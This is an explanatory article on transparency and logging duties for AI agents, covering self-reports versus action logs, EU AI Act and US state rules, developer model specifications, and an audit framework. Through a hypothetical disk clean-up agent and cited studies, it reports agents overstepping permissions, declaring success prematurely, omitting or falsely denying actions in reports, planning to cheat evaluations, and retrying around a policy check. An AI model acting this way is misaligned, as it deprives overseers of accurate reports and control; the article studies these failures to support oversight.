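# Transparency obligations for AI agents: what an agent must report and how its decisions can be inspected

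## What is an AI agent asked to be transparent about?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that affect the world outside it. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves any action to the user, an agent can delete a file, send a message or make a payment itself. Transparency obligations are duties to open that activity to examination. They cover what information the agent had, what it planned to do, what it did and what it could not do. They also cover its classification decisions, such as whether a request was routine or needed a person's approval. These duties come from laws, contracts, technical standards and company policies. They are owed to the overseer, the person or body that must be able to understand, approve, stop or later judge what the agent does. The overseer may be an engineer on call, a customer, an auditor or a regulator.

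When applied to software, verbs such as "know" and "intend" are shorthand for computational processes and don't imply that the system has human-like intentions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses "pursue" and "choose" in the same way.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. The model cannot act on other systems by itself, so ordinary software called the scaffold assembles its input, passes its requests to other programs and feeds the results back. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, describes an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop to make sequential decisions and determines for itself how to accomplish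 a task. A tool is an external function such as a web browser or a code executor. A tool call is the agent's request that a program carry out an action, such as running a command or querying a database. Because a separate program executes the request, that program can record what happened regardless of what the model later writes about it.

There is no sharp line between agents and other software. For inclusion in their index, Staufer and colleagues required, among other things, that a system reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools. In *Building effective agents*, the software developer Willison relays a distinction by two engineers at the AI company Anthropic between a "workflow", where the programmer fixes the pattern in which models run, and an "agent", where the model directs its own process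 and tool use. This matters for transparency because an outsider can learn much about a workflow by reading its code, whereas an agent's path is decided only as it runs.

Before an agent acts, a classifier often has to sort the incoming request. A classifier is a rule or model that assigns an input or an action to a category, such as "routine" or "needs approval". Dispatch is the decision about which tool, model, other agent or person gets the task. The two are usually combined, and the combination is called routing. Guidance from Anthropic describes routing as a step that classifies an input and directs it to a specialised follow-up task. In AWS's *Workflow for routing*, a language model interprets the category of a request and hands it to a suitable tool, workflow or subordinate agent. *The CASE Framework*, a 2026 paper on governing agents in companies, mentions escalation systems in computer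 operations that route incidents from automatic recovery to investigation by an AI and then to a human, who is paged. The category that an incident receives at the start can therefore determine whether any person looks at it.

### A disk that is 92% full

A monitoring program finds that a database server's disk is 92% full and alerts an operations agent. The agent classifies the alert as routine, so it doesn't call anyone. It sends the alert to a clean-up tool, which deletes files and returns a result. The agent reads the result and reports, "40 GB freed, nothing lost."

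Suppose the disk holds 500 GB. The clean-up then reduced usage from 460 GB to 420 GB, or 84%, and the alert clears. A reader can easily confirm the first half of the report from these figures, but not the second half, because disk usage would be the same even if the deleted files included archived database logs that an engineer will need the next time the company restores a backup.

This kind of work is still difficult for the best systems. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested operations agents on 20 realistic tasks modeled on site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large computer services running. Across 3,000 runs, the highest score was 65%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A one-line report of success could hide any of the common failures, which included repairs that did not last, agents declaring success too early, and actions the agents had no permission to take.

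### Five questions for the agent

An overseer who reads "40 GB freed, nothing lost" might first ask what the agent knew. A useful answer lists the information the model had when it acted: the alert and its timestamp, the standing instructions, and the names, sizes and dates of the files. It also names the relevant sources that the agent did not consult. An engineer who reads "the agent saw file names and dates but did not read the backup schedule" knows where to look next, whereas "the agent analysed the disk" is too vague for that. Even a complete list of inputs omits the general associations the model learned in training, for example about which folders are usually safe to empty.

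Asking what the agent intended means asking about its goal and plan. A useful answer here gives the criterion for choosing files and the point at which the agent would stop, such as "delete temporary files older than 30 days until usage falls below 80%". If the agent reports this plan before deleting anything, an overseer can reject it, or can later compare it with the outcome. In the example, that comparison would show a discrepancy, because the clean-up ended at 84%. If the agent writes its statement of intent afterwards, it can fit the statement to whatever happened.

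To report what it did, an agent needs to list its tool calls in order, with their targets and results, including attempts that failed. An entry such as "Ran the clean-up tool" is not enough, because the overseer needs to know which files were deleted and whether the agent first tried a different command that was refused.

The agent is also asked to report what it could not do or verify. It could confirm that the deletions succeeded and that the database still answered queries. It probably could not confirm that no future restore would need the files, and it may have had no access to the backup server. In a useful report, the agent separates what it checked from what it assumed and identifies who could settle the rest. For example, it might write, "I freed 40 GB, and the database responds. I did not check whether backups depend on the deleted files."

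Finally, an overseer may ask why the agent classified the alert as routine. If a fixed rule treats every disk alert below 95% as routine, the overseer can see that 92% falls under the threshold and can dispute the rule. A classification decision is inspectable when an outsider can retrieve and test its input, rule, version, score and threshold. If a language model chose the label without recording a score, there may be little to retrieve except the label and an explanation that the model generates on request. The reason for the label matters beyond the single run because a bad rule will also misclassify the next alert of the same kind.

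Auditors usually come later and ask broader questions. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company's agent that emails confidential information to an outsider. They reduce the inquiry to what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that nobody can answer these questions with confidence for most deployed systems. An auditor can use the five answers above in such an inquiry, provided the auditor can tell how far to rely on each one.

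### Records and self-reports

How much weight an answer carries depends mainly on who produced it. An action log is the record that the software around an agent keeps of the agent's actions. A self-report is anything the agent itself says about its knowledge, intentions, actions or limits. When the clean-up tool's program writes an entry for each file it deletes, it adds to the action log. If the agent then says "40 GB freed, nothing lost", that is a self-report. The statement may well be true, but the agent could have generated it even if it were false.

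A transcript is the full sequence of messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results in one run, so it mixes software records with the model's own statements. (Dubois and colleagues use "log" in a wider sense that includes all of this.) The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a model writes before it answers or acts. It looks like a record because software captures it, but its content is the model's own. If the chain of thought reads "these are only temporary files", the transcript proves only that the model generated those words, not that the files were temporary or that this consideration led to the deletion. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) value reasoning text as a source of hypotheses about what went wrong, and cite a case in which an agent openly wrote out its plan to cheat on an evaluation. They caution, however, that such text does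 not always faithfully reflect the process that produced the action. *AgentEvolver* (2026), which describes a system with detailed tracing, states the general rule that recorded observations do not independently certify a judgment the agent wrote itself.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared self-reports with logs in 5,115 agent sessions and found that a report referred on average to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Some gap is inevitable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, but the paper emphasizes how wide the gap is, with a median of 59 actions per session and four claims per report. More worryingly, reports left out more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written, but this correlation does not show that the omissions caused the changes. Reports can also be false. In *Characterizing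 LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), an experiment with planted code, 3 of the 13 final reports that mentioned the security problem denied that the code had run, although independent file-system records showed that it had.

Logs cannot replace self-reports. Claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", need checking the most, but *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* points out that they are also the hardest to confirm directly from an action log. "Nothing lost" is one of these claims. The log can list every deleted file without showing whether anyone needed them. Finding that out takes a separate test, such as a trial restore from backup. The table shows what each kind of evidence can contribute to the five questions.

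| Question | Record made by surrounding software | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| What did it know? | Inputs that reached the model; files it opened | Which inputs it relied on; background assumptions |
| What did it intend? | The time and wording of any plan it wrote, without proof that the plan was sincere | Goal, reasons, stopping point |
| What did it do? | Tool calls, targets, results, errors | A readable summary to compare with the log |
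| What could it not do or verify? | Refused permissions, failed calls, absence of a check | Doubts, guesses, untested assumptions |
| Why was the alert routine? | Input, rule, version, score and threshold, if the classifier stores them | An explanation after the event |

The record provides the strongest evidence about an agent's actions. For intentions, it can do little more than preserve the agent's own words so that an overseer can compare them with its behaviour. The evidence about an agent's limits falls in between. A log may show that the agent never queried the backup server, but the overseer can learn only from the agent's output that it regarded the question as open.

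### The origin of the agenda

Much of the current discussion goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper published when agents could do little more than search the web or create calendar events. Chan and colleagues asked for "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They worried that agents take people out of the loop. A system that takes several consequential actions in quick succession can do damage before anyone notices, and some harms become visible only much later. They use "visibility" rather than "transparency" because it is the more common term among regulators, and they separate both from explainability, which means being able to understand why a system generated a particular output. Why an agent treated an alert as routine is a question of explainability, so it falls largely outside what they asked for.

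The paper assesses three measures. Agent identifiers let other parties know that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. In the disk example, an identifier attached to the deletion request would let the server's administrators distinguish the agent from a colleague who uses the same account. Real-time monitoring software examines activity as it happens and flags or blocks what looks wrong. It is suited to catching violations of clear rules, such as a deletion outside the permitted folders, and doesn't need to store anything. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs for later investigation. Of the three measures, logs would be the one to help if someone discovered the archive was missing only when trying to restore it six months later.

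The deployer, the organisation that operates the agent and serves it to users, is mainly responsible for all three measures because it can see the agent's inputs and outputs by default. The measures rely little on the agent's account of itself, though Chan and colleagues mention logs of internal reasoning and self-critique. They proposed the measures for study rather than immediate adoption, largely because of privacy, since a detailed record of an agent that handles someone's affairs is close to a record of that person. In a companion blog post with the same title, Chan adds that users who run agents on their own hardware are outside the deployer's controls, and that information reduces risk only if somebody has a process for acting on it.

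*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which gives agents an advantage over human employees in transparency. But it also found that visibility into agents remained limited.

### The system and the single run

An overseer can ask about an agent in general or about what it did on a particular night. Documentation describes the agent's model, tools, tests and known weaknesses. It might state, for example, that the clean-up tool deletes only temporary files in two named folders. To find out which files the tool deleted after the 92% alert, the overseer needs evidence from the run, but that evidence won't show whether the deletion was a one-off or a fault that earlier tests had already exposed. Chan and colleagues propose an "agent card", a set of information attached to an identifier, that covers both the underlying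 system and the specific instance. Entries about the system include evaluation results, and entries about the instance include its goal, permissions and available tools. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact model and system version, which lets an investigator match a run to the right documentation.

Public information about both the safety of agents and their individual runs is patchy. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents as of the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents had their own system card (a developer's report on tests and risks), as distinct from one for the underlying model. Ten of the 30 provided detailed action traces with visible chain of thought, while six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. The survey relied on public sources and correspondence with developers and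 did not test the products, so some companies may keep better records than it could find. For many of the agents sold to businesses, it was unclear from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs at all. A company that buys such an agent to manage its servers may not learn what records it can inspect until after the agent has wrongly deleted something.

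## Who must report what, and to whom?

A company that buys an agent to manage its servers depends on other companies for much of what it can learn about the agent. One firm may have trained the language model, and another may have built the agent around it and sold it. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, gives these companies different duties. The provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in a professional capacity. Separate rules cover the developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model inside an agent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) that one operator can be both provider and deployer. For example, a firm that builds a clean-up agent for its own servers would hold both roles,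 so some of the information it owes as provider would be owed to itself as deployer.

The duties in the EU AI Act depend on how a company uses an AI system, and none fall on the agent itself. The Act does not mention AI agents by name, as a developer of log-signing software notes in Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. The heaviest duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as filtering job applications, scoring credit and triaging emergency calls.

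### Logs, instructions and oversight

Suppose an agent reads job applications, looks up the candidates and ranks them. Article 12 requires the provider to build the agent to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring after the sale and the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. Article 12 lists specific contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It leaves open whether the recruiting agent must log every tool call or only one entry per ranked candidate.

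Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it can create risks, and how to collect and interpret its logs. The instructions don't include the logs themselves, which the deployer still has to obtain.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, noticing anomalies, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires the agent to write an account of its reasons.

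Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The limit to logs under their control matters when an agent runs on the provider's computers, because the provider may hold the detailed record while the deployer sees only a summary. Six months is also short for damage such as a missing archive, which may be discovered only after the log has been deleted.

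Nobody has to submit these logs routinely, but under Article 21 a national authority can obtain them from the provider with a reasoned request. Job applicants get much less information. The deployer must tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and in some cases they can demand an explanation of the decision.

The Act also regulates what one company must tell another. If a firm adapts a general office agent to rank job applicants, that firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specifies that the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which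 gives sellers of general-purpose agents a reason to include this restriction in their terms.

### When the duties apply

The same amending law, usually called the Omnibus, postponed most of the high-risk duties. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems such as the recruiting agent on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The table shows who bears each duty, who benefits and when it starts.

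| AI Act duty | Who bears it | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12: automatic logs | Provider | Deployer; authorities on request | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 13: instructions for use | Provider | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14: human oversight | Provider, through the design | People who oversee the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
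| Articles 19 and 26: keeping logs | Provider and deployer | Authorities on request | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 50(1): disclosing that a system is AI | Provider | People who interact with it directly | August 2026 |
| Article 73: serious incidents | Provider | National authority or the EU's AI Office | August 2026 on paper |

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. But the new dates apply even if the standards are not ready. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

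Some agents may be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. It is unclear how the rule on design changes will apply to agents, because providers often replace the underlying model while keeping the product's name. A new model can change which tools an agent calls and what it reports, so there is a good case for treating the replacement as a significant change.

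### Would the disk agent be high-risk?

The agent that cleared the 92% full disk would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, the most likely reason would be its use in critical infrastructure. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An online shop's order database is not critical infrastructure. A server at a large cloud company might be, but the agent would still have to be a safety component.

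The Omnibus narrowed that term. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation do not qualify, and freeing disk space seems clearly to fit both descriptions. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* cites the European Commission's draft guidelines, which treat an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk because of its direct safety function. The clean-up agent could run in the same centre without being high-risk.

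Under the amended Article 6, however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if a company uses it only for automation, so the provider's stated purpose doesn't settle the matter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reads the Commission's draft guidance on classification the same way. If the database held live readings that a water company needs to detect dangerous pressure, a clean-up that stopped the database could endanger people, and the agent might qualify. The definition also covers the safety of property, but the draft's examples concern physical danger, so the claim that deleting an archive of business records brings the agent under the Act seems weak. In November 2026, The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft.

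In the ordinary version of the example, the AI Act does not require anyone to keep the agent's log, even after December 2027. The Help Net Security article calls developers' agents "probably high-risk", which is plausible for agents that screen or score people but much less so for those that maintain servers or write code. Other laws may still apply. If the deleted files contained personal data, EU data protection law could require the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Otherwise, the customer's access to the record depends mostly on its contract with the supplier.

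### Reporting serious incidents

The record of a particular run is most likely to reach a regulator under Article 73 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

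A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider without a usable log could struggle to establish either. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could hinder a later examination of the causes. For an agent, this could mean preserving the exact model version and instructions.

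The report normally goes to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The Omnibus made an exception for agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as an agent OpenAI builds on its own model. Reports of serious incidents involving these agents go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which passes the information to a national authority. The exception doesn't cover critical infrastructure, so reports of those incidents still go to the national authorities.

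It is unclear how much of this has practical effect yet. White & Case read the delay as covering only Chapter III of the Act. On that reading, Article 73, which is in a later chapter, has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, and The Legal 500 lists their section as postponed. A provider could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 73 does not require it to report any incidents before then.

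Developers of the most capable general-purpose models cannot use that argument, because a separate article has required them since August 2025 to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

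### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidelines on the article, published on 20 July 2026, address agents specifically. According to DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The second disclosure goes further than the usual chatbot notice. A hotel clerk, for example, needs to know which guest or company an agent is acting for, especially if something goes wrong with the booking.

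A provider often cannot predict whom an agent will contact. Mishcon de Reya report that the provider should then design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. This also holds when several agents work together. A vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough, nor is a notice in the terms and conditions. If someone asks whether they are talking to a machine, the system must answer honestly.

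The provider need not give notice where it is obvious that the system is AI, but the guidelines interpret this exception strictly. DLA Piper gives an internal tool for properly trained staff as a possible example. The disk agent's reports to its own engineers might therefore need no label, but an email asking an outside supplier if they still need some files would need one.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The guidelines apply this to content that an agent produces for people to perceive, but exclude source code, the agent's intermediate reasoning, and messages between machines that no person reads. So the clean-up agent's chain of thought and tool calls need no marking, and Article 50 does not require anyone to keep them.

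The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Breaching the duties themselves can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) argues that even full compliance has a limited effect, because people can learn from a label how content was made but not whether it is true. A notice that an AI wrote "40 GB freed, nothing lost" would not make that claim more reliable.

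### State laws in the United States

American states have concentrated on the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly the risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and summarise their risk assessments. These documents describe the model and the company's procedures, so a customer can't use them to find out what an agent did on the customer's server.

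A developer must report an individual event only if it is grave enough to be a "critical safety incident". It must notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model. They also include a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This last category is the closest the law comes to addressing an agent's honesty, but the duty to report is the developer's, not the agent's. An agent that falsely told a customer "nothing lost" would be far below the reporting threshold.

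New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under both laws, developers report incidents to the state rather than to the customer whose data an agent has deleted.

### The rules that developers write for their models

No law requires an agent to report that it skipped a check. The closest thing to such a duty is in developers' documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) includes a case similar to the disk example. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI treats this as a misunderstanding of the task. It wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, to ask when appropriate, and to take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as deleting a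 file or sending an email.

Several rules in OpenAI's Model Spec amount to reporting duties. If the model cannot fulfil an instruction, it should say so and then carry out the remaining instructions if it can. It should also act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets what it may do towards the goal, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists considerations for controlling side effects, including keeping actions proportionate, avoiding irreversible steps and reducing bad surprises. Under these rules, the clean-up agent should have asked before deleting archived logs that nobody had mentioned.

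OpenAI does not extend this openness to everything the model writes. Some of its models generate a hidden chain of thought that users and developers can see at most in summarised form. OpenAI says it hides this text because it may contain material that violates its policies, and for competitive reasons. A customer may therefore receive an agent's report without the reasoning text that preceded it. OpenAI also treats truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override, so the honesty of an agent's report depends partly on the deploying company's instructions.

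Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be proactively transparent with the people and organisations it acts for about its motives, its reasoning and anything relevant to safety. Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching, and be honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. If it declines part of a task, it should make that clear instead of quietly delivering worse work. Anthropic adds that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before a destructive action. The constitution relies less on ranked rules than the Model Spec does, and more on explained reasons that Claude is supposed to apply with judgment.

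Both documents describe the behaviour the companies aim for in training, not what the models reliably do. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, which it usually writes to run up to three months ahead of current behaviour. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI has released test scenarios for checking models against the Model Spec, which makes departures easier to find.

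Neither document gives a customer an enforceable claim against the model. If the clean-up agent falsely reports that nothing was lost, it has violated its developer's stated intentions, and the developer may correct the training, but the customer must still seek a remedy under the contract or general law. The documents are of some use to an overseer, because a published rule that an agent should mention what it could not do makes it possible to call an omission a fault. Without that rule, the developer could describe the omission as brevity.

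### Standards and the Singapore Consensus

Technical standards are supposed to turn the AI Act's general wording into requirements that engineers can implement. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act. Two draft standards cover logging by AI systems: the European prEN 18229-1, which also covers human oversight, and the international ISO/IEC DIS 24970. Neither was finished when the Help Net Security article appeared in spring 2026. If they are still unfinished in December 2027, providers of high-risk agents will have to decide for themselves how detailed a log must be and defend that choice to an authority.

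The most specific guidance on agents is non-binding. It comes from the companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which followed a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026. One of the report's ten principles is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Under this principle, the agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The deployer should configure the logs for its own setting, protect them and monitor them for signs of trouble.

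This would give the owner of the full disk more than the AI Act does, since the principle applies whether or not an agent is high-risk. Bengio and colleagues also want developers to provide an interface where users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. They cite an earlier OpenAI proposal for an "action ledger", which would let users check an agent's actions without approving each step in advance.

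Bengio and colleagues see regulators and standards bodies converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The EU's legal text does not go as far as they describe, because Article 12 requires automatic logs but does not mention tampering. Their examples from Asia are more specific to agents. China's national computer emergency response team has recommended a complete log-auditing mechanism for users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A 2026 guide from the country's internet regulator calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. Singapore's framework for agents uses each agent's identity to track its behaviour and establish who is accountable for it.

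The companion report also assigns a duty to whoever operates the software that coordinates several agents on a task: they should keep the agents' records coherent across company boundaries. If the disk agent asked another company's agent to do the clean-up, each company could have a complete log of its own side and still be unable to show which instruction led to the deletion. The AI Act's division into providers and deployers does not clearly cover this duty.

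## What must a log of an agent's actions contain?

An engineer who finds a database archive missing needs to know whether the agent deleted it, whether the agent had permission to, and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues use questions like these to determine what a log must contain for an auditor to answer them.

The goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed its rules and, if it did not, who was responsible. This requires auditability, which means that the system produces, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence, checking them against the rules and assigning responsibility. Even an excellent auditor can tell a company little about its archive if the clean-up tool never recorded which files it deleted.

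### Five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of a complete audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is "comply" or "violate", r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different quality of the log, and these five qualities are their dimensions of auditability. The table applies the dimensions to the disk example, with invented details.

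| Dimension | Part of the verdict | Disk example |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened (s) | The agent deleted 212 files, 40 GB in total |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context (c) | First attempt, after a 92% alert, with no approval step |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied (ν) | Violation of "deletion needs prior approval" |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible (r) | The clean-up tool, called by the operations agent on behalf of the database team |
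| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy (σ) | The logging software signed each entry |

Action recoverability concerns actions relevant to some rule, such as tool calls, database queries, file operations and approvals. It does not require a record of everything that happened inside the model. Nian and colleagues measure coverage, the share of these actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the share of the necessary fields that are preserved for each one. The two can differ widely. If an agent takes 20 relevant actions and the log lists all of them, but each entry has only two of the eight fields an auditor needs, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

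Lifecycle coverage is about which phases of a run, such as a retry, an approval or a hand-over to another agent, the log captures. The paper also measures how much of the run is missing from the log, because a log that captures nine out of ten phases may be missing a single step or a thousand.

A log has policy checkability if a program could use it to determine whether the agent obeyed a given rule. For responsibility attribution, the log must record every link from the component that carried out an action back to the person or organisation that initiated it. Evidence integrity is lowest in a file that anyone can edit unnoticed and highest in signed records that an outsider can verify.

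Nian and colleagues argue that each dimension can fail while the other four hold, so an audit needs all five. They do not formally prove that the list is complete. They leave each organisation to decide what scores are good enough, and offer no evidence on where to set the threshold. They have not yet used the framework for a complete audit of a real system. For now, it is most useful for finding gaps in a proposed log.

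### When a log cannot settle the question

Suppose the company's rule is that deletion needs prior approval. The log shows that the agent ran a delete command at 02:14 and that the command succeeded, but it contains no approval event. The log is not enough to determine whether the agent followed the rule, because the engineer on call may have approved the deletion in a chat program that does not write to this log. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record and write the result as ⊥.

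The paper states the general point as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields needed to test a rule. For the deletion rule, F might contain the deleted files, the time of the deletion, the approval decision, the time of that decision and the files it covered. Let R be the set of fields that the log preserves about all the steps that could help decide the rule, including any approval step. The rule is decidable only if F ⊆ R, meaning that every field in F is also in R. If F includes the approval decision but the logging software has no field for approvals, the condition fails and the result is ⊥ (undecidable), no matter how many more entries of the same kind are logged.

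Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of decidability. It matters more in practice, because one missing field affects every rule that relies on it. If a log omits approvals, a company can't use it to check whether someone approved a payment, an email to a customer or a change of permissions. If eight of the company's 20 rules depend on approval, it can check at most 12 of the 20, however much else it records. Later analysis cannot recover a field that the software never stored and that left no trace elsewhere.

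The proposition is a little too strict for rules that combine conditions. Suppose the rule is "delete only temporary files, and only with approval". If the log shows that the agent deleted an archive, the agent broke the rule whether or not anyone approved. Under the proposition, though, the rule is undecidable when the approval field is missing. Splitting it into one rule about file type and another about approval solves the problem.

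A company could also change the rule to "deletion needs an approval recorded in this log". A deletion without a recorded approval would then be a violation, even if someone had approved it by phone. This seems sensible for destructive actions, since it gives the people who run the agent a reason to keep the log complete. The rule works only if a missing approval entry reliably means that nobody recorded an approval, rather than that the software lost the entry. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot by itself distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred but was not recorded. They suggest that software might need to log the start and end of each phase explicitly.

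The analysis covers only rules that a program can check mechanically. A program could not check "Delete nothing that anyone will need" this way, even if the log included an approval field.

### One adequate entry

A shallow log entry for the deletion might read "02:14, clean-up tool, success, 40 GB freed". This entry would count towards coverage because the action appears in the log. The next table shows what an adequate entry would add, again with invented details.

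| Field | Adequate entry | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 02:14:07 to 02:16:31 UTC | Whether an approval came before or after the deletion |
| Run and position | Run 8841, entry 17 | The link to earlier and later steps |
| Agent and model | Operations agent 3.2, with the exact model version | Whether other runs of the same version have the same fault |
| Trigger | Disk alert at 92%, received 02:13:40 | Why the agent acted at all |
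| Tool and arguments | Clean-up tool, delete, full paths of 212 files | Which files are gone |
| Result | 212 deleted, none failed, 40 GB freed | Whether the command only partly succeeded |
| Earlier attempts | None | Whether the agent got round a refusal |
| Rule in force | "Deletion needs prior approval", version 4 | Which rule to test the action against |
| Approval | Not requested | Whether the agent had permission |
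| Requested by | Operations agent, for the database team | Who set the deletion in motion |

From this entry, an auditor can conclude that the agent violated the rule. "Not requested" is much more informative than a blank, but the software that handles approvals has to record it, because a value the agent enters itself is only a self-report.

If someone had approved the deletion, the entry should record who approved it, when, and the exact request. The wording matters because an engineer who agreed to "clean up the disk" may not have agreed to delete 212 archived files. The engineer can also use the list of paths to see which files to look for in the backups.

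### Retries, refusals and hand-overs

Nian and colleagues consider retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-overs among the most neglected parts of current agent logs. In their example of the company agent that emails confidential information, a policy check blocks the first email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the database query and the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell a straightforward run from an attempt to get round the check.

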